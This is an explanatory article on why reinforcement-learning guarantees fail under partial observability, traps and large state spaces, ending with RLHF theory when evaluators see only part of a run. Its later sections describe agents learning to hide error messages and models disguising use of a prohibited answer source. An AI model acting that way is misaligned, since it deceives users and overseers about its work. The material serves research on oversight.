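# Why tabular and episodic reinforcement-learning assumptions fail in the real world: partial observability, non-ergodicity and infinite state spaces

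## What tabular, episodic reinforcement learning assumes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. Researchers call the program the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward. The agent starts without a description of the environment, and its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Programs trained this way have flown helicopters and have played backgammon and Go at the level of the best humans.

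Some of these learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find the best way to act, but only in environments that meet certain conditions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis on what can be proven without these conditions, lists the usual ones: the agent sees everything relevant, the environment has finitely many states, and the agent can recover from any mistake. A very small environment is enough to show what each condition does.

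### A robot on six squares

Picture a robot on this grid:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Pit | Goal |

The robot can try to move up, down, left or right, and a move into an outer wall leaves it where it is. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, falling into the pit gives −10, and every other move gives 0. Each square is a state. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. Under the best policy, the robot goes up from the start, right twice, and then down.

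The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows the policy from that state. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, each additional step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, so under the best policy C is worth 10, B 9, A 8.1 and the start 7.29. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected discounted reward for taking that action and following the policy afterwards. Moving right from the start has a Q-value of −10.

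This grid is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an environment in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. How the robot reached B doesn't affect what happens when it moves right from there. Outcomes can be random. For example, the wheels may slip one time in ten, as long as the probability of slipping depends only on the square and the move.

Each run on the grid, called an episode, ends at the goal or in the pit. Somebody then puts the robot back on the start, which is called the reset. The number of steps in an episode is its horizon, H. The best policy needs four steps.

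### Q-learning and the visits it needs

A tabular method keeps a separate estimate for every state and action. The robot can act on four squares and has four moves, so its table has sixteen entries. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, changes one entry after each move:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. The maximum is over all actions b available in s′. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate.

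Suppose that every entry starts at 0 and that α is 0.5. The robot reaches C for the first time, moves down, and collects 10 at the goal. Nothing follows the goal, so the entry for "C, down" becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (10 + 0) = 5. In the next run the robot moves right from B to C. That move pays nothing, but the best entry for C is now 5, and the entry for "B, right" becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 2.25. If the robot takes the same path each time, the first four runs give these estimates:

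| After run | Start, up | A, right | B, right | C, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Correct value | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The estimates spread backwards from the goal by one square per run. Without a reset the table would stop at its first line.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries converge to the correct values with probability 1. Their theorem requires bounded rewards and learning rates that shrink over time. For each entry, the rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets both conditions. A constant rate of 0.5 works on the grid only because nothing there is random. The condition they consider most important is that the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often.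 They concede that this is a strong demand, but add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. When rewards are random, for example, any finite number of tries can be misleading.

The theorem does not specify how the visits are generated. It does not require them to form a continuous sequence, so the experience could in principle arrive in any order. An agent that has to gather its own experience relies on resets, which return it to the start however the last run ended, and on some randomness in its choices.

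A greedy learner, which always takes the action with the highest current estimate, can get stuck at once. If the robot starts with every entry at 0 and breaks ties in the order up, right, down, left, it moves up from the start to A and then pushes against the top wall forever, because nothing it experiences changes an estimate. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy action. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives the greedy action a probability of 1 − ε + ε/m and each of the others ε/m, where m is the number of actions. For the robot, with ε at 0.1, these are 92.5 percent and 2.5 percent.

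If ε stays fixed, the agent keeps making random moves after it has learned the best policy. Singh and colleagues show that ε can shrink with the number of visits to a state, for example as c/n with c between 0 and 1, slowly enough that the agent still tries everything infinitely often but becomes greedy in the limit. They also assume that every state can be reached from every other, because effective learning typically requires revisiting each state many times. Learners have done well without meeting the conditions for this guarantee. The same paper lists a backgammon program, elevator control and space shuttle scheduling as successes of purely greedy learning.

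Convergence in the limit leaves open how much the agent loses on the way. The standard measure of that loss is regret, the reward lost by the learner compared with a reference policy, usually the best one. Ignoring the discount, a run that ends in the pit costs the robot 20 points of regret, because it receives −10 where the best policy receives 10. Leike quotes a bound by Auer and colleagues from 2009 under which, up to logarithmic factors, regret after t steps grows no faster than

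d · S · √(A · t)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The diameter d is the average number of steps it takes to travel between the two states that lie furthest apart. Because √t grows more slowly than t, the regret per step shrinks towards zero. The formula also shows where the assumptions enter. If there are infinitely many states, S is infinite and the bound is empty. If the agent can fall into a state from which there is no way back, d is infinite, with the same result.

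### The assumptions Leike listed

Leike's list has four entries. The fourth, that a computer could in principle simulate the environment, is the only one the thesis keeps.

Full observability means that the agent needs no memory to act optimally. Leike's counterexample is a trip to the supermarket, where a shopper has to remember what to buy because nothing in the shop shows what is missing at home. The robot on the grid also needs memory if its sensor reports only the column, because the start and A then look alike and share one row of the table. Moving right is the best action on A and the worst on the start, so experience on one square distorts the estimate for the other. No fixed choice works in that column, because always moving up leaves the robot against the wall and always moving right drops it into the pit. A robot that remembers whether it has already moved up can choose the right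 action on both squares.

An MDP whose state is hidden in this way is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The agent receives only observations that depend on the state. Abel and Herrmann's university lecture *Reinforcement Learning Beyond the Markov Property* (2025) gives the example of a larger 14 by 14 grid in which the agent sees only a 7 by 7 patch and its own direction, so many different positions can produce the same view. Learning in POMDPs is much harder than in MDPs, provably so in the worst case.

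A table requires a finite number of states, and in practice there must be few enough for the agent to visit each one many times. The Atari 2600, a 1970s game console whose games became a standard test for learning agents, has 128 bytes of memory. Leike calculates that it therefore has at most 256 to the power of 128 states, a number with 309 digits, though most of these never occur in play. In such cases, researchers replace the table with a function, often a neural network, that estimates values for states the agent has never seen. The theorem that Q-learning converges then no longer applies. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge without a table, and in 2016 Leike knew of no convergence guarantee for nonlinear functions such as neural networks.

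Including more memory in the state increases the number of states. Leike points out that any environment fits the definition of a POMDP if each complete history of actions and observations counts as a state. The state then includes everything relevant, but a history grows with every step and so never occurs twice in one life, which means an agent with a table row for each history would never use the same row twice. The robot on the grid avoids this problem because it needs to remember only one fact, and designers of practical systems look for similar summaries. In general, though, nobody gives the agent a summary that is both short and sufficient.

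The remaining assumption is that the agent can recover from any mistake. This holds in Atari games, where an agent that loses simply restarts the same game. It can correct any mistake with more practice, so it has no strong incentive to explore carefully. But a robot that drives off a cliff, in Leike's example, may suffer fatal damage and then cannot learn from the fall. Leike observes that some real mistakes must be avoided without a single training example, and that humans do this through reflexes and through what others teach them, such as how to cross a street. The learning algorithms of the time learned about bad states only by visiting them.

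The conflict appears in the grid if the pit is permanent while the goal still leads back to the start. If the robot steps right from the start, it falls into the pit and the value of that move becomes −5, but the robot can no longer move, so it cannot use that value. Even if it already knows the best path and explores with ε at 0.1, a random move sends it into the pit in about 5 percent of runs, and on average it reaches the goal about eighteen times before that happens. A smaller ε delays the fall. Shrinking ε as c/n does not prevent it, because that schedule is slow enough to make every action in every state recur forever, as convergence requires, and one of those actions is moving down from B into the pit.

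### Two meanings of "ergodic"

Leike calls the assumption of recovery "ergodicity", and much of the AI safety literature uses the word in that sense. The word has another sense, from the study of random processes, that concerns averages. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process ergodic if the average reward over one endless run equals the average over many parallel runs at any given step. The distinction matters because the standard objective, expected reward, averages over parallel runs, while a single deployed machine goes through only one.

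Their example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and goes through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1 percent chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. Averaged over many robots that make one trip each, the direct route earns about 89 points and the safe route 80. A single robot that keeps taking the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually and earn nothing afterwards, so its average over an endless run is zero.

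In this case both kinds of ergodicity fail because destruction is permanent, but either kind can fail without the other. If every reward is the same number, the two averages are equal no matter how many fatal states there are. When each gain or loss multiplies what the agent already owns, as with an investor who stakes a share of current wealth, the averages can diverge even though the agent can recover from any single loss.

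Textbook definitions of an ergodic MDP are stricter than either sense. In Leike's version, the agent must be expected to get from any state to any other in finite time under every policy. The version that Baumann and colleagues take from Martin Puterman's textbook requires all states to form a single recurrent class under each fixed deterministic policy, which means that the agent returns to every state again and again, wherever it begins. Even the grid with resets fails both tests, because under the policy "always move up", a robot on A stays on A and a robot on C stays on C.

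In a communicating MDP, as Singh and colleagues define it, every state can be reached from every other under some policy. (Leike calls this "weakly communicating".) The grid with resets is communicating because even the pit leads back to the start, but the grid with a permanent pit is not. This property is close to what safety researchers mean by recovery, though slightly stronger than they need. For example, a door that locks behind the agent makes the MDP non-communicating, but it does no harm if nothing of value lies on the other side.

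In a *recoverable* environment, the agent can get back from any mistake. A *trap* is a state, or set of states, from which the agent can no longer reach good outcomes. *Ergodic rewards* have the same average over one endless run as over many parallel runs. The word "ergodic" appears on its own only in discussions of a source's own definition.

Dropping one of these conditions removes a guarantee, but learning may still succeed. The evidence on whether it fails begins with proofs, followed by controlled experiments with Atari games, robots and language-model agents. Tests and incidents involving agents that act on real systems come last because they are closest to actual use and offer the least control over what caused the outcome.

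## What is proved about learning when part of the state is hidden

The robot with the column sensor needs to remember only one fact, but in most problems nobody knows in advance which facts will matter. The general solution is to keep a probability for every state the agent might be in and revise these probabilities after each action.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by six components. Four describe an ordinary MDP: the states, the actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the expected reward R(s, a). The other two are a set of possible observations and the probability O(s′, a, o) that the agent observes o when action a has led to s′.

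The agent's probabilities over the states are its belief state, b. Suppose it takes action a and then observes o. Before the observation, its probability of having landed in s′ is the sum, over all states s, of T(s, a, s′) · b(s). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability of seeing o in s′ and divides by the overall probability of seeing o, so that the new beliefs add up to 1:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

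Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. The agent is equally likely to start on any of those three. Each time it tries to move east, it has a 90 percent chance of doing so and otherwise moves west. If it doesn't see the goal after one move, it assigns probabilities of 10, 45 and 45 percent to the first, second and fourth squares. If it still doesn't see the goal after a second move, these become 10, 16 and 74 percent, so it can infer that it is probably on the fourth square even though all three squares look the same.

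A correctly computed belief state contains everything in the history that matters for future rewards. The agent can therefore treat its beliefs as the states of a new MDP and look for the best action in each. This avoids storing an ever-growing history, but even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs, so a table of beliefs is impossible. Updating the belief also requires T and O, which a learner doesn't know at the start.

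### The tiger problem

The best-known small POMDP has two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85 percent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger placed at random.

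At first both sides are equally likely. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, the update gives 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. A second report of "left" gives 0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15), or about 0.97. If the second report is "right" instead, the belief returns to 0.5.

| Reports so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the door on the right |
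|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | −45 |
| One "left" | 85% | −6.5 |
| Two "left" | 97% | +6.7 |

Listening brings no reward by itself, but it is the best first action because it improves a later choice. When many decisions remain, the optimal policy that Kaelbling and colleagues computed is to keep listening until one side is two reports ahead. This takes about 2.7 reports on average and yields a net reward of about 4 points per door opened. If the reports are right only 65 percent of the time, the agent must listen until one side is five reports ahead, so a worse sensor also requires more memory.

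An agent that looks only at the latest report cannot do this. On average it is never more than 85 percent sure, and at that level opening a door loses points. Its best policy is to listen forever and lose one point each time.

The loss from ignoring the past has no upper limit. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, prove this with two states that look identical. In each state, one action earns R points and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action costs R points and leaves it where it is. The two states differ in which action is the good one. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

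| Policy | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Sees the state and always picks the good action | 10 |
| Alternates between the two actions | at worst 8 |
| Picks at random with equal odds | 0 on average |
| Always picks the same action | at best −8 |

Multiplying R by a thousand multiplies every gap by a thousand. The third row also shows that randomness can help an agent without memory, whereas an agent never needs to randomize in a fully observed MDP. Alternating is much better still, but the agent has to remember its last action.

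The convergence guarantee for Q-learning is also weaker in such problems. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan show that if the agent treats observations as states and explores with a fixed random policy, Q-learning still converges under similar conditions. But the values it converges to are generally incorrect. Unlike in an MDP, they also depend on how the agent explored, because exploration determines how often the agent is in each hidden state when it sees a given observation.

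### Planning with a known model

Planning means computing a good policy from a complete description of the POMDP. It requires computation but no experience. For fully observed MDPs, the amount of computation grows polynomially with the size of the description.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that solving a partially observed Markov decision process over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class. They are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and almost all computer scientists expect them to take more than polynomial time. Even with unlimited time to prepare, an agent probably couldn't carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory at each step.

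Planning remains hard in the worst case even if we accept an approximately optimal policy or consider only memoryless ones. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) cites proofs that approximately optimal planning is also PSPACE-hard and that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard.

Planning can be unsolvable in principle when an agent acts for an infinite or indefinite time with only probabilistic information about the state. Madani, Hanks and Condon prove in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can decide, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. With discounted rewards, it is also undecidable whether the exact value exceeds a given threshold, but this is less serious because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, a long enough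 finite horizon approximates that value as closely as anyone wants.

### The hidden combination lock

A learner has to discover the model through experience, and here the usual measure of cost is the number of episodes. This can be enormous even when planning is trivial. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved this with a combination lock whose state the agent cannot see. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, describe a simple version:

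1. Each of the H steps has two hidden states, "good" and "bad", and the agent starts in the good one.
2. In the good state, one of the A actions is the next digit of a secret code and leads to the next good state. Every other action leads to the bad state.
3. From the bad state, every action leads to the next bad state.
4. Both states produce the same observation until the last step.
5. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it is in the good state at the last step, and 0 otherwise.

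With ten actions and seven steps, the code has six digits and a million possibilities. A failed episode rules out only one of them, because the agent cannot tell which digit was wrong. The agent needs about half a million episodes for an even chance of finding the code, and each extra step multiplies this number by ten. In general, with A actions and horizon H, the number of episodes needed is A to the power Ω(H), meaning the exponent grows at least in proportion to the horizon.

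If the agent could see whether it was in the good or the bad state, the same lock would take at most 55 episodes. It would notice a wrong digit immediately, keep the digits it had already found, and try a different digit at that step in the next episode. Two hidden states per step are enough for the proof because the agent cannot test the digits separately without one bit of information, whether it is still on track.

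More memory wouldn't help, because the best policy enters the digits in order and needs only the step number to know which comes next. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that the learner still needs exponentially many episodes even if it considers only memoryless policies and the transitions are deterministic. In their version the reward is noisy, and arrives with probability ½ + ε for the correct code and ½ for every other code. This is equivalent to a row of slot machines, one for each code, where the learner must find the one that pays slightly more often. The number of episodes needed also grows by a factor of 1/ε².

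The result rules out an algorithm that learns every POMDP quickly. It doesn't show how many real problems resemble the lock. Some do by design, such as a password prompt that rejects a wrong entry without indicating which characters were correct. But Liu and colleagues list poker, StarCraft and certain robot tasks as partially observable problems in which practical systems have succeeded.

### Observations that reveal a little

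The lock depends on observations that contain no information about the hidden state until the end. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) showed that learning becomes feasible when every observation carries some information, provided there are at least as many possible observations as hidden states. Liu and colleagues extended this result to a larger class they call weakly revealing POMDPs.

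Their condition concerns a matrix in which each column lists the probabilities of the observations in one hidden state. The smallest singular value of this matrix must be at least some α greater than 0. Roughly, α measures how much a difference between two beliefs changes the probabilities of the observations. For the tiger's reports the columns are (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85), and α is 0.7, so if the probability that the tiger is on the left rises by 10 percentage points, the probability of hearing it there rises by 7. If the reports were correct 65 percent of the time, α would be 0.3, and at 50 percent it would be 0.

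The condition requires any two mixtures of states that have no state in common to produce different distributions of observations. This is stricter than requiring each pair of states to look different. Suppose one state always shows red, another always shows blue, and a third shows each color half the time. Any two are easy to tell apart after enough observations, but the third has the same distribution of observations as an equal mixture of the first two, so α is 0.

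A single observation cannot satisfy this condition if there are more hidden states than possible observations. Liu and colleagues therefore also allow the information to come from m consecutive observations, with suitable actions in between. The full tiger problem needs this version with m = 2, because what the agent hears after opening a door is random. It learns about the tiger's new position only if it then listens.

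The algorithm keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. It then picks the one that predicts the highest reward, follows the best policy for that model, and adds the resulting episode to the data. If the prediction was wrong, the new data tend to rule the model out. For weakly revealing POMDPs, the number of episodes needed is polynomial in the number of states, actions and observations, the horizon and 1/α. The exponent still depends on m but no longer on the horizon.

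*Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares what the best known algorithms need with the least that any algorithm must need in the worst case. In the table below, S, A and O are the numbers of states, actions and observations, and the goal is a policy within ε of the best. The table leaves out the horizon and logarithmic factors, and the upper bounds assume that O is at least on the order of S · A.

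| Information comes from | Episodes that suffice | Episodes that any algorithm needs |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | S² · O · A / (α²ε²) | S · √O · A / (α²ε²) |
| m observations (m ≥ 2) | S² · O · Aᵐ / (α²ε²) | (S^1.5 + S · A) · √O · Aᵐ⁻¹ / (α²ε²) |

Halving α quadruples both bounds. With ten actions, each additional step the agent needs to identify the state multiplies the bounds by ten, so a lock that produces a hint only after many steps still takes a lot of data to learn.

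Chen and colleagues also found that regret over T episodes can grow as slowly as √T when one observation is enough, but grows at least as fast as T^(2/3) in the worst case when several are needed. Over a million episodes, ignoring other factors, that is a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000. An agent that needs several observations may have to give up reward to get information, as the listener does with the tiger.

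These results bound how much experience a learner needs, but the computation can still be infeasible. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues must solve a planning problem in every round, and a naive implementation takes exponential time. But Jin and colleagues give an algorithm that is efficient in both experience and computation when the hidden state changes deterministically, and Liu and colleagues report that Golowich and colleagues found a planning method that takes only slightly more than polynomial time under a condition close to their own.

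### Other cases where learning is feasible

Some problems that are not weakly revealing can also be learned efficiently. In a latent MDP, the hidden part of the state is fixed for the whole episode, like the type of patient a doctor is treating. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) gives the first algorithm that learns these problems efficiently with no further assumptions, provided there are few types. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the number of types, and an earlier lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this.

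Designers can also make a problem easier by using a simulator to show the agent the hidden state during training, even if the finished agent will have to do without it. A common method is to train an expert that sees the state and then have a second agent imitate it. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) shows that this can fail to find a near-optimal policy. In the tiger problem, for example, an expert that sees the tiger never listens, so its imitator has no example of listening to copy. The paper also identifies a condition under which the method works with polynomial amounts of both experience and computation.

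In other problems the agent can measure the hidden state, but measuring has drawbacks. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) study a health app that sends users reminders to exercise. The app can ask users how committed they feel, but frequent surveys annoy them and may make them less responsive later. Gao and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of samples is enough for any problem of this kind with finitely many states, provided that the measurement reveals the true state. They also note that the agent may never be able to stop measuring, because even with a perfect model it can't know how a random process has changed since the last measurement.

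Two results from 2026 relax other assumptions. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) treats the last few observations and actions as if they were the state, much as Atari agents receive several recent frames at once. It proves that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy of this kind from a single continuous run, without resets. The proof assumes that the influence of old observations fades. Specifically, after every step, whatever the history, the belief must keep at least a fixed minimum of probability spread over the states in a fixed pattern. The tiger problem violates this condition because the tiger stays put while the agent listens, so the first report counts as much as the tenth. Any environment in which an early event has permanent consequences that the agent can become almost certain about also violates it.

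Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (*Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, 2026) recover an explicit model of the hidden states from random exploration, under weaker conditions than earlier methods of the same type. Their method can handle the tiger problem, among others. They assume random exploration can reach every state from every other. If the agent gets stuck in one part of the environment, it learns only how that part works.

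The overview of the field in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the theory as focused on special classes of problems in which the observations contain enough information to recover or approximate a compact hidden state. Its examples of partial observability are a medical system that observes symptoms but not the disease, a dialogue agent that observes words but not intentions, and a robot that observes pixels but not its exact position. Whether a guarantee covers any of these depends on facts that are hard to establish. For example, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues takes α as an input. A game's designer can calculate α, but calculating it for a hospital would require first listing all the hidden conditions that matter and stating how often each produces every possible test result.

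Some facts about hidden states cannot be learned from observations. Shaw and colleagues construct two POMDPs with different hidden dynamics that give the same probabilities for all future observations, whatever the agent does. If the agent observes its reward, the difference cannot affect how much reward it gets. The difference can matter if someone later sets a goal that refers to the hidden states. A person who judges an agent from partial observations may face the same ambiguity.

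## What is proved about human feedback when the evaluator sees only part of what happened

In the tiger problem, the agent lacks information but receives the correct reward. When a person supplies the reward, the agent may have a full record of what it did, but the reward may be wrong because the person sees only part of the result.

This can happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that developers use to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In its simplest form, a person compares runs in pairs and picks the better one each time. A program then fits a reward function to these choices, so nobody has to write down what makes a run good. The agent learns to maximize that function.

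The usual theory of RLHF assumes that people make fewer mistakes when the difference between two runs is large. If G is a run's return, meaning its total discounted reward, the probability that a person prefers run x to run y is

1 / (1 + e^(−β · (G(x) − G(y))))

where β measures how consistent the person is. With β = 1, a run that is better by one point wins 73 percent of the time, and a run that is better by four points wins 98 percent. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in returns. With enough comparisons, the program can therefore work out the return of every run up to a constant, which has no effect on which policy is best.

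### Why training favors what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, kept this model of choice but dropped the assumption that the person sees the whole run. The agent sees the full state, but the person sees only observations that depend on it, such as a log file. The person forms a belief, which gives a probability to each run that could have produced these observations, then averages the returns of those runs and compares the averages.

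The program that fits the reward function takes no account of this. It treats each choice as a comparison of complete runs, so it mistakes the person's estimates for true returns. The return it assigns to run x is

apparent return of x = Σ B(z | o) · G(z)

where o is what the person observes of x, and B(z | o) is the probability the person gives to run z after seeing o. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the policy with the highest average apparent return.

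In the main example, an agent sets up software on a user's computer. It first installs graphics drivers, which are worth 1 point, and can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points, and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5, because the user dislikes hidden errors.

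The person sees only the log, which is the same for a hidden failure as for stopping after the drivers. If the person considers these two explanations equally likely, both have an apparent return of −2, the average of the true returns of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. A visible failure has a return of −4, so it looks worse than a hidden one. If half of all attempts succeed, hiding errors has a true value of (11 − 5) / 2 = 3 and an apparent value of (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5.

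The table shows this case and one in which success is rarer and the person more suspicious:

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value (50% succeed, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% succeed, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

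In the first case, the agent learns to hide errors although logging them is better. Logging would look better only if the person were more than 83 percent sure that a missing message meant a hidden failure. In the second case, the best policy is to stop, but stopping looks like a cover-up, so the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

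Lang and colleagues define these two failures by how far the person misjudges each run. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short, or zero. Both are averages when applied to a policy. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows:

- *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value;
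- *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error and a lower true value.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Overjustification gives the person a more accurate picture, but the agent sacrifices too much to provide it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

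The theorem compares the policy that RLHF selects, which is best by apparent value, with a policy that is truly best. If neither is best by the other's standard, and each state always produces the same observation, the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the truly best one.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the apparent value minus the true value equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The selected policy looks better than the truly best one but is actually worse, so this difference must be larger for the selected policy. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher than the best policy's, or its underestimation error lower. In the first case in the table, hiding errors raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5. In the second, logging errors instead of stopping lowers the underestimation error from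 5.4 to 0.

Partial observation does no harm if an open log and a hidden one lead to the same ranking of policies, so the theorem doesn't imply that the resulting policy is always bad. The theorem also covers methods such as direct preference optimization, which train on people's choices without first fitting a separate reward function.

More careful answers from the person cannot always solve the problem. In another of the paper's examples, an agent has three actions. Two of them lead to outcomes that look identical to the person, but the better of these two occasionally leads to the third action's outcome instead. If the person prefers the outcomes that look identical, the agent learns the worse of the two actions, because it leads to an outcome with that appearance every time. If the person prefers the third action's outcome, the agent learns the third action. No pattern of answers makes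 RLHF single out the best action.

### What the program can recover if it models beliefs

The program could instead take into account what the person saw and believed. Lang and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback would then reveal only the average return that the person expects for each observation, up to a constant. Two return functions that agree on all these averages lead to identical choices, so no algorithm can tell them apart from the feedback alone.

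In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the person considers the two cases equally likely, adding 100 points to success with suppressed errors and subtracting 100 from success with open logging does not change any of the person's choices. A program could therefore infer a reward function that strongly favors suppressing errors, even with a perfect model of the person's beliefs.

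The ambiguity can also disappear. In a similar example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a Python package for numerical computing. By default the log shows only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. But a run's return is the sum of the rewards of its states, and these states also occur in runs that the person can identify. Those runs determine the value of making no attempt, and the value of a silent success then follows from the average of the two. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

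Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated choices. Ordinary RLHF produced a suboptimal policy in all four settings they report, and modeling the person's beliefs led to the optimal policy in three. In one of those three, the feedback was still ambiguous, and they attribute the success to luck.

Outside such small examples, somebody would have to specify a belief about every possible run, and people don't form beliefs that detailed. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling what people expect about the features that matter to them, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a theory of this kind. Its guarantee requires the assumed model to cover the person's actual beliefs. Ordinary RLHF doesn't meet this condition because it treats those beliefs as correct.

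### How realistic the evaluator is

In the theory, the evaluator calculates expected returns and makes random errors in a fixed pattern. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't do this. They consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

The assumption that the person's beliefs stay fixed while the agent changes is more favorable to the paper's conclusion. If the person knows the agent's policy and reasons perfectly, a policy's apparent value always equals its true value. A person who knew that the agent always suppressed errors would conclude from a missing message that something had certainly failed, so hiding errors would appear to be worth 3 points, which is its true value. Real evaluators fall between fixed beliefs and perfect knowledge. Someone who occasionally checks the computer could learn to distrust a clean log, but only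 after the agent has begun to produce such logs.

It is also doubtful that people have stable preferences for a program to recover. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between pieces of text, and people failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps. In a separate test, Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the reward signal. The usual measure of accuracy barely changed, so developers who relied on it would miss the damage.

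The theory also leaves out what an agent tells the person, because it assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment. A chatbot's own account of its work may be most of what a user sees. *RLHS* (2025) points out that the theory also considers only the interaction itself, while the consequences of bad advice may appear later.

Experiments with language models support part of the prediction. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). This resembles deceptive inflation, although the experiment didn't measure what the evaluators believed.

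*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small language models on a search task in which they had access to a prohibited source of correct answers. The models used this source less than 1 percent of the time before training, and almost 100 percent of the time after training that rewarded only task performance. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, they also presented what they found there as ordinary search results. Training had a less consistent effect in a role-playing task, where it raised the rate of deception from 88 to 93 percent in one model and lowered it from 69 to 31 percent in another. Because the rewards came from automatic scoring, the search experiment shows the effect of ignoring how an agent gets its results, but doesn't test the theory's account of human beliefs.

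### Hiding information from someone with the same goal

An agent trained with RLHF is rewarded for approval even when the person giving it is mistaken. In an assistance game, the AI and the human receive the same payoff, but only the human knows at the start what that payoff depends on. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an AI in this kind of game would ever hide information when each side sees only part of the situation.

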